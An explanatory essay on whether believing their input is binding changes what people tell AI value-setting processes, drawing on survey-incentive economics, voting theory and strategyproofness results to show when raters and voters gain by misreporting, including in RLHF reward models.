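# Does Believing Their Input Is Binding Change What People Tell AI Value-Setting Processes?

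## What AI value-setting processes ask, and what makes an answer binding

Companies that build AI models have to decide how those models should behave, such as which requests to refuse, how to handle politics and what to do when the model does not know the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, sometimes working with non-profits, have begun asking the public to vote on rules, rank sample replies or discuss a policy in groups. A value-setting process is any procedure that collects people's views in order to decide how an AI model should behave. Its result is binding if the organiser has committed in advance to adopt whatever the process decides.

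A commitment like that might change what people say. Someone who expects her vote to become a rule may think harder about it, or exaggerate her view to influence the outcome. If she expects nothing to happen, she may use the vote to vent frustration, or click through without reading.

### One vote, from the screen to the model

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on rules from the public. They presented a sample of about 1,000 American adults with the statement "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity." Participants could choose Agree, Disagree or Pass/Unsure.

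Participants could also add their own rules. Moderators cut the 1,127 submissions to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. To measure consensus, software sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, then multiplied the estimated share who agreed with a rule in one group by the share who agreed in the other. A rule needed a product of about 0.723 to be kept, so one with 90% support in the first group and 80% in the second (0.72) would have narrowly missed. Voters could not have known this threshold because the researchers set it after the voting, at the point where the public's list held as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own.

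The researchers kept the rule about confidence but changed its wording twice. When they merged similar statements, "never" became "should not". Then they rewrote every rule to suit the training method, in which a model compares possible replies, and this one became an instruction to choose the reply "least likely to provide information without high confidence" in its validity. This turned a flat ban into a preference, so the model could still choose a guess if the alternative was worse. The model trained on the public's list was a research model, though one clause from the list was later used to train a model that Anthropic released, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024).

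Company review can also keep a participant's answer from having any effect. In the study behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), people ranked sample replies, and researchers and a reasoning model inferred rule changes from the rankings. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside, weighing matters that the participants had not considered, such as whether a permissive rule could help someone manipulate people on a mass scale. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

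Input that survives review goes into a model specification, a document that sets out in ordinary language how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for human readers. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. It writes the constitution primarily for the model, treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and has Claude use it to produce training data.

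Neither text guarantees behaviour, and both companies say so. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the document or teach something that conflicts with it, and that a model may give the right replies in training for reasons that cause it to behave wrongly elsewhere. In early 2025, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained on a constitution follows individual principles in it. OpenAI has since released tests that compare its models' behaviour with each section of the Spec.

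Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, so a rule that the public had voted for could be added to the list. In the new one, Anthropic explains its reasons at length. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of October 2026, likewise reorganises that company's guidance around five underlying values. Drafters now have to decide what a vote on a single sentence implies for a page of reasoning, which probably gives them more discretion than before.

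### A scale of influence

Ovadya and colleagues grade processes by how much power the organiser has handed over. At the first level, the public's answers inform the organiser's decision but do not bind it. At the second, the process produces a finished rule that takes effect unless the organiser vetoes or amends it through a procedure fixed beforehand. At the third, the organiser cannot veto the rule, provided it is feasible. The fourth and fifth levels concern who starts such processes and who sets their terms. Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at the first level and say that a prior commitment to adopt the result could have raised it to the third.

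To study how people answer, it helps to divide the lower end of the scale more finely and to add two arrangements, a stated chance and a threshold, between advice and full commitment. Some of the examples below are real. In a survey called the Public Record, for instance, Anthropic gathers Americans' views on AI and presents them as research. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content decisions, makes binding rulings on individual posts, though Ovadya and colleagues point out that it was not designed to represent the public.

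| Rung | What the organiser undertakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No use | Nothing | A practice question before the real ones |
| Research only | To study the answers and perhaps publish them | Anthropic's Public Record survey |
| Advice with a promised answer | To consider the result and say what it did with it | A company that accepts or rejects each recommendation in writing |
| Stated chance of adoption | To carry out the result with an announced probability | An experimenter who enacts the group's vote if a coin lands heads |
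| Adoption above a threshold | To adopt any rule whose support passes an announced bar | A company that will adopt every rule with 80% support |
| Full commitment | To adopt whatever the process decides | An Oversight Board ruling on one post |

Real processes do not always fit on one rung. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes dialogues with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. This is consultation, and it reaches the third rung only if the company commits to reporting what it did with the advice. When a rule stands unless the company vetoes it, participants also have a chance of seeing it adopted, but nobody tells them how large that chance is. A threshold commits the company to adopting any rule that meets it, but leaves the company free to adopt or reject the rest.

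Ovadya and colleagues also separate commitment from the ability to bind. A company can promise in good faith to adopt a rule and then fail to get its model to follow it. This is a current problem for language models, because a company fully controls the text of its specification but controls the model's conduct only as far as its training methods work. A company making a careful promise therefore has to state whether it covers the text or the conduct.

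### What people believe, and how much one vote weighs

The scale describes what organisers do, but participants act on what they believe, and they may be wrong. A sceptic may dismiss a sincere promise, and a trusting person may read "help us shape our AI" as a promise when the answers are going to a research archive.

The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves, whose theory links influence to truthful answers, call a survey question consequential when the respondent thinks the results might influence an agency's actions and cares about the outcome. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2009) sets out this definition and its implications. An answer is therefore consequential if it has some chance of changing an outcome the respondent cares about, and binding input is the strongest case. Perceived consequentiality is how far the respondent believes the answer has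 that chance, whatever the organiser intends. A person who never uses chatbots and does not mind how they behave faces an inconsequential question even if the organiser fully commits to acting on the answers.

A company that promises to adopt the result of a vote gives the group complete power over the outcome, but each voter may still have almost no influence. The implementation probability is the stated chance that the organiser will carry out a person's choice or a group's vote. Pivotality is the degree to which one person's answer alone determines the result. In a simple vote, the chance that one person's answer changes what happens is the implementation probability multiplied by the chance that the answer tips the result.

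The chance that one person's vote changes the result is often tiny. Huang and colleagues collected 38,252 votes on 275 statements, or about 140 votes per statement if spread evenly. Suppose a rule passes by simple majority and 140 other people have voted on it. One more vote decides the result only if the others have split 70 to 70. If each of them is as likely to agree as to disagree, that happens about 7% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of agreeing, it happens about once in three million. Promising to adopt the result raises the probability of implementation to one but doesn't change these odds. Any effect of a binding promise in a large vote must therefore come from people who overestimate their influence, or from people who care about taking part in a real decision even when their vote is unlikely to change it.

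### Four reasons for the same vote

Return to the rule that an AI should never provide information unless it is very confident. Four people press Agree.

A pharmacist thinks a plausible guess about a dose is worse than saying nothing, and she wants the rule as written. Her answer is honest because it reports the view she holds.

A journalist thinks the rule is too strict, because he would let a chatbot guess if it labelled the guess. But another statement on the list says the AI should be as helpful to the user as possible, and he expects it to win. He votes for the rule to give the drafters something to set against that statement, though he would reject the rule if it stood alone. His answer is strategic, meaning that it departs from his real view to move the result toward that view.

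A lawyer once had a chatbot invent a court case for her and is still angry about it. Pressing Agree feels like telling the company off. She would find a chatbot that obeyed the rule tiresome, though she has not thought about that. Hers is an expressive answer, which a person gives for the satisfaction or image of saying it and not for its effect. (An expressive answer can be true as well. The pharmacist may also enjoy pressing the button.)

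The fourth person is on a train, wants to reach the end of the survey, and has pressed Agree on every statement since the tenth. His answer is careless and doesn't reflect any view. Organisers know this type of respondent well. Huang and colleagues, for example, admitted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, partly because their pilots had drawn more junk submissions without that filter.

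The data file shows four identical votes. If the company then announced that every rule with majority support would enter its specification word for word, the pharmacist would have no reason to change. The lawyer might picture herself using the AI and switch to Disagree. The man on the train might start reading the rules. The journalist could go either way, because his manoeuvre would be more likely to work but also more likely to leave him with a rule he dislikes. Across a whole sample, shifts like these could cancel out, so an unchanged total would not prove that belief in influence had affected no one.

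### Why honesty about values is hard to check

Experimenters who ask what people would pay can detect false answers by assigning the values themselves. Poe and Vossler describe laboratory votes in which, if a proposal passes, everyone must pay a set amount, say $5, and each participant receives a sum she has been told privately. A participant assigned $7 gains $2 if the proposal passes, so the experimenter can count her no vote as a departure from her interest, though concern for the others in the room might still explain it. Poe and Vossler also distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. A question or voting rule is incentive compatible when no one gains by misreporting, which is a matter of theory. Whether people's answers match their values is an empirical question, and answering it requires knowing the values.

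A person's view of how a chatbot should talk about religion is what economists call a "homegrown" value, one she brings with her rather than one assigned to her. On many questions about AI, people may barely have formed a view. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the public's preferences for model behaviour as a latent and probably contested construct. A person who has never considered whether an AI should guess may form an opinion within seconds of reading the question. She reports it sincerely, but it doesn't reflect any opinion she held before.

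Views about rules also concern other people. Sympathy for other participants blurs the measurement in a laboratory vote on money, but it is much of what a vote on a rule for a product with millions of users is about. The journalist might want a chatbot that guesses freely for himself and a stricter one for his elderly father. Both preferences are honest, and a button marked Agree doesn't show which one he should report.

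Reflection can also change an answer. Someone may honestly vote one way after a glance and another way after an afternoon of argument. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its own study, in which people judged replies with little time to deliberate and without weighing one principle against another.

Poe and Vossler point out that a respondent who does not believe the organiser will carry out a proposal as described may give a truthful answer to a different proposal. This applies to questions about values as well as prices. A voter who wants "rarely" is answering honestly when she agrees with a statement that says "never", if she assumes the company will soften it to "rarely". In the case of Collective Constitutional AI, that assumption would have been roughly correct.

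The most workable definition counts an answer as honest if it matches the view the person holds when she gives it, about the proposal as she understands it. How well she has thought the matter through is a separate quality. The two are easy to confuse because a promise that answers will be binding could make them more considered without making them more honest, and both effects would look the same in a table of votes.

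### Which evidence bears on the question

The most direct test would be to tell a random half of the participants in a value-setting process that the result will bind the developer, and the other half that it is for research. Both statements would have to be true, and everything else would have to be the same for both groups. Other kinds of evidence are less direct, for different reasons.

Economic theory can show when a person has a reason to misreport, given her aims and beliefs, but not whether real people notice that reason. Some controlled experiments randomly assign people to different probabilities that a vote will be carried out. This method is close to ideal, but the experiments mostly concern money or goods with a price. Economists also compare survey answers with real choices to measure hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say when their answers have no consequences and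 what they choose when their choices do. Comparing surveys with real referendums extends this work to public questions and ordinary voters. The weakness of these referendum comparisons is that people who believe a survey matters may differ from those who do not in other ways, such as trust in government or interest in the issue.

Experiments in which people's choices train an algorithm usually involve small stakes and simple tasks. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls deal with contested values, under mandates of varying strength. Assembly members are chosen by lot to study an issue and vote on recommendations, while deliberative polls survey a random sample before and after briefing and discussion. However, governments do not assign mandates at random, and assemblies with strong mandates tend to differ from those with weak ones in topic, budget and publicity as well. The AI projects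 have the right question and setting, but a project that gives all its participants the same instructions cannot show how they would have answered under different ones.

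## When influence makes the honest answer the best answer

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, asked how a rational person would answer different types of survey question. They found that self-interest favours the truth for some types. Many economists had believed that anyone who can gain from a survey will lie in it. They based this on Paul Samuelson's 1954 warning that people have a selfish reason to give "false signals" about how much they want a public good, such as clean air.

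Carson and Groves start from the idea that a person will use her answer to a consequential question to get what she wants. If the question is inconsequential, every answer leaves her equally well off, so economic theory predicts nothing about what she will say. They made an early version of this argument with Mark Machina in a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). People with nothing to gain or lose may well tell the truth, but that paper rejects the common assumption that they will.

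### A single yes/no question

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a rule that an AI should never provide information unless it is very confident. The company will adopt the rule with a probability equal to the share who agree, so each yes vote adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of adoption. The pharmacist values the rule at +5, compared with 0 for no rule.

If 600 of the other 999 voters agree, her yes vote raises the chance of adoption from 60% to 60.1%. Her expected value is 3.005 if she votes yes and 3.000 if she votes no. If only 200 of the others agree, the figures are 1.005 and 1.000. She gains 0.005 from an honest yes in both cases, so she doesn't need to guess how the others will vote. Someone who values the rule at −5 would lose 0.005 by voting yes, so they do best with an honest no.

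*Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) gives a short proof of the general result. The gain from voting yes instead of no is Δp × v, where Δp is the amount by which a yes raises the chance of adoption and v is what the rule is worth to the voter. As long as Δp is above zero, it affects only the size of the gain or loss, and v determines which of the two a yes brings. If Δp is zero, the pharmacist does equally well voting yes or no.

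Under majority rule, a vote matters only if the others tie. An honest vote therefore never does worse than a dishonest one and occasionally does better, a property economists call weak dominance. When the chance of adoption equals the share of yes votes, every vote changes that chance, so an honest vote is always better than a dishonest one.

A vote does not have to be binding for the honest answer to be the best one. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004) show this in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* by loosening a binding referendum one step at a time. They make it advisory, let the chance of action rise gradually with support, let the government consult the result only some of the time, and poll a sample instead of the whole population. None of these steps changes the best answer, so the ordinary opinion survey that results has the same incentives as a binding referendum.

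For AI developers, this means that promising to consider the result of a yes/no vote can give people as good a reason to be honest as promising to adopt it. In theory, the amount of influence people have doesn't matter, as long as they have some.

### What else has to be true

Influence alone is not enough. Vossler and colleagues draw four conditions from Carson and Groves's work:

- People care about the outcome.
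- The authority can make everyone pay for it.
- The question asks for a yes or no to a single proposal.
- More yes votes make adoption more likely, at least some of the time, and never less likely.

The single-proposal condition also requires that the organiser adopt the proposal as described and that the vote affect no other decision. If any of the four conditions fails, an honest answer may no longer be the best one.

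If the first condition fails, v is zero. Payment must be compulsory because people otherwise have a reason to exaggerate their support. Suppose a charity asks people whether they would give $50 towards a park. Those who want the park should say yes, because strong support encourages the charity to launch an appeal. They can then give little or nothing and hope that others will pay. The survey therefore overstates what the park is worth to people, and the donations understate it. Carson and Groves (2011) question why anyone would treat the gap between the two figures as the survey's error in their later commentary, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*. People have the same reason to exaggerate their interest in a new consumer product, since saying yes may bring it to the shops without committing them to buy it.

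Most rules for AI models involve no payment, but people can opt out of some and not others. If a company asks whether to add an optional strict mode in which the model never guesses, anyone who might use it one day should say yes, because she can leave it off. Support of 90% would therefore not show that 90% of people want strict answers. If the company asks whether to make the model strict for everyone, supporters would face the extra refusals themselves, so honesty is again the best strategy. The Environmental Law Institute paper gives a similar example, in which the owner of a bar with a single draught beer asks customers whether to replace a $1 domestic brand with a $2 import. A customer cannot have both, so he should choose the import only if he prefers it at that price.

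Extra support must also never count against a proposal. If a company drops any rule with more than 95% support because it suspects an organised campaign, a supporter who expects a landslide should vote no.

Links to other decisions are harder to rule out. In many places, a school board that loses a vote on a funding proposal can then propose only a smaller one. A voter who prefers the proposal to the current budget, but prefers a smaller increase to both, has a reason to vote no. The same could happen with AI rules. Suppose a teacher values "never guess" at +2 and "rarely guess" at +5, and thinks that if "never" fails, the company will adopt "rarely" with a probability of 60%. Failure is then worth 3 to her, compared with 2 for success. If she had the same influence as the pharmacist, 0.1 percentage points, an honest yes would lower her expected value by 0.001.

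A yes can also lead to an unwanted decision. If the teacher fears that the company will take strong support as permission to refuse many other kinds of question, she leans towards no even if she likes the rule. When a yes might bring something extra that everyone wants, people lean towards yes. Carson and colleagues show that, under reasonable conditions, this excess of yes votes shrinks as the original vote becomes more likely to bind. The share of yes votes can therefore fall as influence rises, even if everyone is rational. A later vote on the same proposal doesn't distort people's answers, because someone who wants the proposal should vote yes both times.

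A vote with two purposes has the same weakness. In an experiment in Quebec, Vossler and colleagues asked people to vote on tree-planting projects that the researchers might carry out, and told them that government agencies would see the results. Someone who wanted a local row of trees but not a costly provincial programme had to decide which mattered more. An AI developer creates a similar conflict if it adopts rules from a vote and also passes the results to legislators.

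Finally, a voter who expects the company to soften "never" to "rarely" will answer as if the rule said "rarely". Carson, Groves and Machina cite a similar case, a California survey about a plan with a one-time tax. Respondents who thought the state would collect the tax for several years were willing to pay less, and so were those who doubted the plan would fully work.

Vossler and colleagues show that people can still do best by answering honestly when they don't know exactly how an organiser will use their votes, as long as every use they consider possible meets the conditions. This is much easier to achieve with one question than with many.

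### When the honest first choice is wasted

Suppose the company will adopt one of three policies for when its model is unsure: refuse to answer, give a labelled guess, or guess freely. The policy with the most votes wins. The journalist values labelled guesses at 10, refusal at 6 and free guessing at 0. He expects refusal and free guessing to get about the same number of votes, and labelled guesses to get far fewer.

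A vote for refusal might raise its chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, taken entirely from free guessing, so he gains 0.001 × 6, or 0.006. A vote for labelled guesses might raise their chance by only 0.001 percentage points, taken equally from the other two policies. Those are worth 3 to him on average, so he gains 0.00001 × (10 − 3), or 0.00007. Voting for his second choice therefore gains him about 86 times as much as voting for his first. If he votes that way, the company will count him as a supporter of refusal.

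Now suppose he has no idea how others will vote, and thinks a vote for any policy would raise its chance by 0.1 points, with the increase taken equally from the other two. Voting for labelled guesses gains him 0.007 and voting for refusal gains him 0.001, so honesty is again best. Carson and Groves show that this holds in general under this kind of voting rule when people have completely uninformed beliefs about one another. They add that, without further assumptions, nobody knows how far slight knowledge of other people's views outweighs a strong preference for the first choice.

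This makes information about other voters risky. The journalist could learn from a running tally whether his favourite has a chance. Carson and Groves make a related criticism of survey scripts warning people that others say yes too readily. With three options, a person who hears this warning can conclude that her second choice has less support than she had assumed, and vote for it to keep out the third.

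No wording removes the problem completely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, unless one restricts what people may prefer, no question with more than two possible answers can make honesty best in every case. In *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, Carson and Czajkowski describe this result as the starting point of the framework. Honesty is still best in some special cases. For example, if a company offers five chatbot personalities and has to retire one, a person who uses only one of them should name her favourite as the one to keep, because the worst outcome for her is losing it.

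### Which way each format leans

A strategic respondent leans in a different direction depending on the format. The examples below assume that she thinks her answer has some influence.

| Format | Example | Direction of a strategic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, all conditions met | Should this rule apply to everyone? | None, since honesty is best |
| Yes/no on something optional | Should we add a strict mode? | Towards yes |
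| Yes/no with a later decision | Should we adopt this rule, or perhaps a milder one later? | Towards the answer that leads to the better final result |
| Several options, one winner | Which of three policies should we adopt? | Towards the preferred front-runner |
| Repeated choices | Would you accept "never"? Would you accept "rarely"? | Often towards no, to hold out for better terms |
| Open-ended amount | How many extra refusals would you accept? | To zero if the expected cost is too high; otherwise it depends on how the organiser uses the figures |

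Economists have studied repeated choices most closely in surveys that ask about two prices. An interviewer might ask whether someone would pay $20 for a project, then try $40 if she agrees and $10 if she refuses. The second question makes the price seem negotiable. A person who refused $20 but would pay $10 may refuse again in the hope of $5. Someone who accepted $20 and would pay $40 may refuse the higher price because she has already seen a lower one. Carson, Groves and Machina report that people say no to the second question more often than their first answers would predict.

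Collective Constitutional AI had a harder version of this problem, because people voted on many statements and the researchers adopted many of them. According to Vossler and colleagues, when an organiser can carry out several proposals, voters can safely answer honestly only if how much they value each proposal does not depend on which others are carried out. The journalist does not meet this condition, because he wants the strict rule only to balance the one about being helpful.

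A vote on one proposal must also have no effect on another. Collective Constitutional AI matched the length of the public's list to Anthropic's, so a yes for one rule could have helped push out another, though the voters did not know this. If a company announced such a limit in advance, people would have a reason to vote against good rules that competed with their favourites.

An experimenter can make repeated choices independent by drawing one question at random and carrying out only its result. Carson and Groves doubt that survey respondents would believe a promise to do this, because the organiser would throw away most of the information it collected.

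Asking people to name an amount can lead them to understate or overstate it. Suppose a company asks how many extra refusals per hundred questions people would accept in return for fewer wrong answers, and a user expects the change to give her five. If she would accept only three, she should say zero, because the change would leave her worse off and zero does the most to prevent it. If she would accept nine, her best answer depends on what she thinks the company will do. If it adds up the answers and acts on a high total, she should name a huge number. If it only counts who would accept the expected increase, and may give more refusals to people who say they can bear them, she should say five. Surveys that ask what people would pay do collect many zeros, but fewer enormous sums than economists once feared. People have related incentives when developers average their ratings to train a model.

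Strategic answers are hard to spot in the data. A strategic person often deliberately picks her second favourite, but this can look like random variation in standard statistical models. Carson and Groves therefore argue that many tests comparing surveys with market behaviour could miss strategic answers.

People may also manipulate less than they could. Vossler and colleagues asked participants whether thinking about how others might vote had changed any of their own votes. One of 55 people said yes in the group whose votes had no direct financial consequences, compared with 13 of 52 in a group that voted with real money under an undisclosed rule. The researchers suspect that most people knew too little about how the votes would be used to find a useful lie. They caution that people with entrenched views on a hotly debated topic might behave differently, and some questions about AI models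 are hotly debated.

### The jump at zero

If a yes/no question meets all the conditions, a person should answer it the same way whether her vote has a one-in-three-million chance of mattering or is certain to decide the result. The theory makes no prediction only when the chance is zero, so a graph of answers against influence could jump at zero and then stay flat.

Real people may not notice such a fine distinction. At odds of one in three million, the pharmacist's honest vote is worth less than two millionths of a point to her, hardly enough to justify reading the statement, so she may treat her influence as zero. Vossler and colleagues point out that a voter who is certain that others already form a majority believes she has no influence, and so loses her incentive to be honest. If people start to take their influence seriously at different odds, the average will change gradually instead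 of jumping.

People's votes can also shift with the odds of counting because they take more care. Carson and colleagues allow that people may put more effort into a decision when it is more likely to count. Suppose 80% of careful voters would agree with a rule, while careless voters answer yes or no at random. If half the voters are careless, 65% of all votes will be yes. If better odds of counting reduce the careless share to a fifth, the yes share rises to 74%, even though nobody lied in either case.

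The Quebec experiment fits poorly with the idea of a jump at zero. On average, people who faced no direct payment valued a medium-sized planting 32% more highly than people who might have to pay under a clearly explained rule. The two groups' answers matched only when Vossler and colleagues limited the comparison to people who thought the authorities would take at least moderate account of their choices. In theory, even very weak influence should have been enough. The evidence is limited because the group without payments had only 55 people, and some who ticked "very weakly" may have meant "not at all". The survey also didn't explain clearly how the government would collect any payment, which could have weakened the incentive to be honest.

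The jump could also not appear if people are honest even without influence. They may be used to telling the truth, or find it easier than working out a useful lie. Some may care about the decision itself as well as its results. Chen and Schonger, in *Social Preferences or Sacred Values*, propose to detect this motive by varying the chance that a choice has consequences. Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, derive tests of whether people always answer truthfully or do so only when it is in their interest.

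In experiments, people who have no influence tend to overstate what they would pay, and Carson and Groves admit that economic theory does not explain why. They suggest that participants may suspect a hidden purpose, such as choosing people for a later round with real money. If participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another, there would be no obvious reason for them to overstate more often than understate. Some probably either believe they have influence or have a motive outside the theory.

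Czajkowski, Vossler and colleagues (2017), in *Addressing empirical challenges related to the incentive compatibility of stated preferences methods*, point to the more basic difficulty that the key assumptions concern beliefs researchers cannot observe. This makes it easy to explain away an unwelcome result. Carson and Groves do something close to this with a well-known experiment that compared hypothetical and real purchases of consumer goods. They argue that the theory made no prediction if participants thought the hypothetical question had no consequences, and that it predicted overstated interest if participants suspected a yes might lead to a later offer. The result cannot count against the theory on either reading.

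In a fairer test, researchers use a question that meets all the other conditions, tell people the odds that their vote will count, and vary those odds. The share of yes votes should then be the same whenever the odds are above zero, apart from changes in how carefully people answer. Carson and colleagues wrote that a different result would be "very troubling" for standard economics.

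## Incentives to misreport when many answers are combined into one model

Much of the public's input reaches a model as thousands of ratings, rankings and comparisons of sample replies, which the developer has to combine before training on them. How the developer combines them determines whether a person can gain by misreporting. Computer scientists call a method strategyproof, and economists call it incentive compatible, if nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

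The standard method for combining many people's answers into one model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers usually break longer rankings into such pairs. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score replies so that a wider gap between two scores predicts that a larger share of raters will prefer the higher-scoring reply. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well. The reward model gives each reply a single score even when raters disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting the scores then amounts to settling a dispute, as an election does, although developers usually treat it as a statistical problem.

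Rule sets raise the same issue. Collective Constitutional AI scored each rule by multiplying its share of support in one group of voters by its share in another. Suppose each group has 100 members, and a rule has 90% support in the first and 40% in the second. One more yes vote would raise the product by 0.009 if it came from the second group, but by only 0.004 if it came from the first. A supporter's vote would therefore count for more in the second group. Because the software formed the groups from people's votes, she could try to join that group by voting as its members do on statements she cares less about. She would need to know the formula and guess how the groups would form, which would be hard for an ordinary participant.

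### Averages and medians

Suppose a company asks five people how freely its model should guess, from 0 (never) to 10 (always), and adopts the average. Their true ideals are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which average 5. If the last person reports 10 instead of 8, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to what he wants. If the company will adopt the average only half the time, he gains half as much on average by exaggerating, and if it will ignore the answers, he gains nothing. So when a company uses an average, a binding promise gives people more to gain by exaggerating.

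The others can exaggerate too. If all five exaggerate as much as it helps them, the two lowest report 0, the two highest report 10, and the person in the middle still reports 5. The average is still 5, but the company's data now make the public look split between extremes. If the group's true views were spread unevenly around the middle, the average would usually change too.

Now suppose the company adopts the median, the middle answer when all five are in order. If the last person reports 10 instead of 8, the median stays at 5. He can change it only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from his ideal. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ratings of a single reply. A rater who thinks the reply deserves a 3, and expects two others to give it a 6, can lower the average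 from 5 to 4 by answering 0 instead of 3, but the median is 6 whatever she answers.

Some fitted models share the median's protection against misreporting. The median minimizes the total absolute distance from everyone's answers, while the average minimizes the total squared distance. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) describes how fitting a line by absolute distance also means people do best by answering honestly, even if they coordinate their answers in groups.

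This protection can leave a minority with nothing. If three people want 0 and two want 10, the average is 4 but the median is 0. The total squared distance from people's ideals is 120 for the average and 200 for the median. Even the best non-random strategyproof rule on a single scale can produce a total twice as large as the average does, according to earlier work cited in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026). A rule that leaves part of the decision to chance can reduce that worst case to 1.5 times the average's total.

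### When the median stops working

Taking the median of people's answers removes the incentive to lie if the question has one scale, each person has one favourite point on it, and each further step away from that point is worse for them. People's views about AI models often don't meet these conditions.

Someone whose preferences have two peaks can gain by misreporting when the median answer is used. Suppose four people report 2, 4, 5 and 6, and a teacher likes 8 best. She also prefers a cautious model at 4 to one at 5, which she thinks would guess just often enough to catch her students off guard. If she honestly reports 8, the median is 5. Reporting 0 instead lowers it to 4, which she prefers.

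A person's preferred answer to one question can also depend on the outcome of another. Suppose a journalist would let a chatbot guess if it labelled its guesses. The company asks how much guessing to allow and how strong the labels should be, and takes the median of each separately. If he expects weak labels to win, he should ask for less guessing than he would want with strong labels.

A third difficulty matters most for training, where the developer uses ratings to choose between replies. Suppose two other raters give reply A a 3 and a 9, and both give reply B an 8. You think A deserves a 7 and B a 4. If you rate them honestly, A has a median of 7 and loses to B, which has a median of 8. If you give A a 10 instead, its median rises to 9 and it wins. Using the median removes the incentive to misreport only when raters care about the median rating itself, and here you care about which reply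 wins.

### Why no voting rule is safe everywhere

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem explains why such gaps keep appearing. It covers any voting rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, lets them rank the options in any order, and can produce at least three different winners. Unless such a rule always follows one particular person's ranking, someone will in some situation get a better result by giving a false ranking.

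The theorem doesn't apply to a yes/no vote, because such a vote has only two outcomes. It doesn't apply to the median either, because the median removes the incentive to lie only if certain rankings never occur, such as preferring both 0 and 10 to 5. For every other rule that is not a dictatorship, the theorem shows that someone could gain by lying in at least one situation, but not how often such situations arise. Conitzer and colleagues note that uncertainty about the voting rule may weaken the incentive to lie, as uncertainty about other people's votes can. They add that a designer often can't guarantee either kind of uncertainty, just as secrecy often can't guarantee computer security.

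### What a reward model does with comparisons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. A reply that most people find acceptable can therefore beat one that a majority likes best.

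To see how a rater could exploit this, suppose the journalist and two others compare four replies: a refusal, a labelled guess, an unlabelled guess and an off-topic answer. The two others rank them in that order. The journalist prefers the labelled guess to the refusal but otherwise agrees. Each reply appears in nine comparisons, three for each rater. The journalist now lies by marking the refusal below both the unlabelled guess and the off-topic answer.

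| Reply | Wins if all are honest | Wins after the journalist's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Labelled guess | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Unlabelled guess | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Off-topic answer | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

His favourite now has the highest score, although two of the three raters still prefer the refusal. He managed this only because the list included replies that nobody wanted, which he could use to lower the refusal's score.

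The same lie fails if the developer first replaces the votes on each pair of replies with the majority's choice, as Halpern and colleagues say many do. The reward model then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many other replies each reply beats by a majority. The refusal still beats all three of the others by two votes to one. Copeland's rule can also be manipulated, as the theorem implies, but it may take a different lie.

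The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model free to give each reply any score. Real reward models are trained on a small fraction of the possible pairs and have to generalise from them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one reply above another even when every rater prefers the second. A rater who understood the Borda count could therefore still misjudge the effect of lying.

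Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from richer families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American award for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is a serious loss for a poorer student, but her choice counts no more than that of someone who is mildly bored. To gain more influence, she has to mark down rival replies that she likes.

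### What one rater can do, and what honesty costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses training methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately before combining them. In its model, each rater gives a fixed weight to every feature of a reply, such as brevity or warmth, and her satisfaction with the reply is the weighted sum of its features. A strategic rater chooses false weights and answers every comparison as if she held them.

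One of their examples has two raters. We can think of the first as caring only about brevity and the second as caring only about warmth. Reply A scores 1/2 on both features. Reply B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 3/4, and the first rater gets 1/2. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so B wins and she gets 3/4.

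The damage can be much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, including her. The reply she actually prefers has a lot of that feature, so the method picks it. That reply benefits her only slightly, and the group loses almost all of the benefit it could have had. The example depends on the other raters having mild preferences, which add up to slightly less than the strongest preference the method lets one person express. This is a worst case, and an ordinary group of raters might never come close to it.

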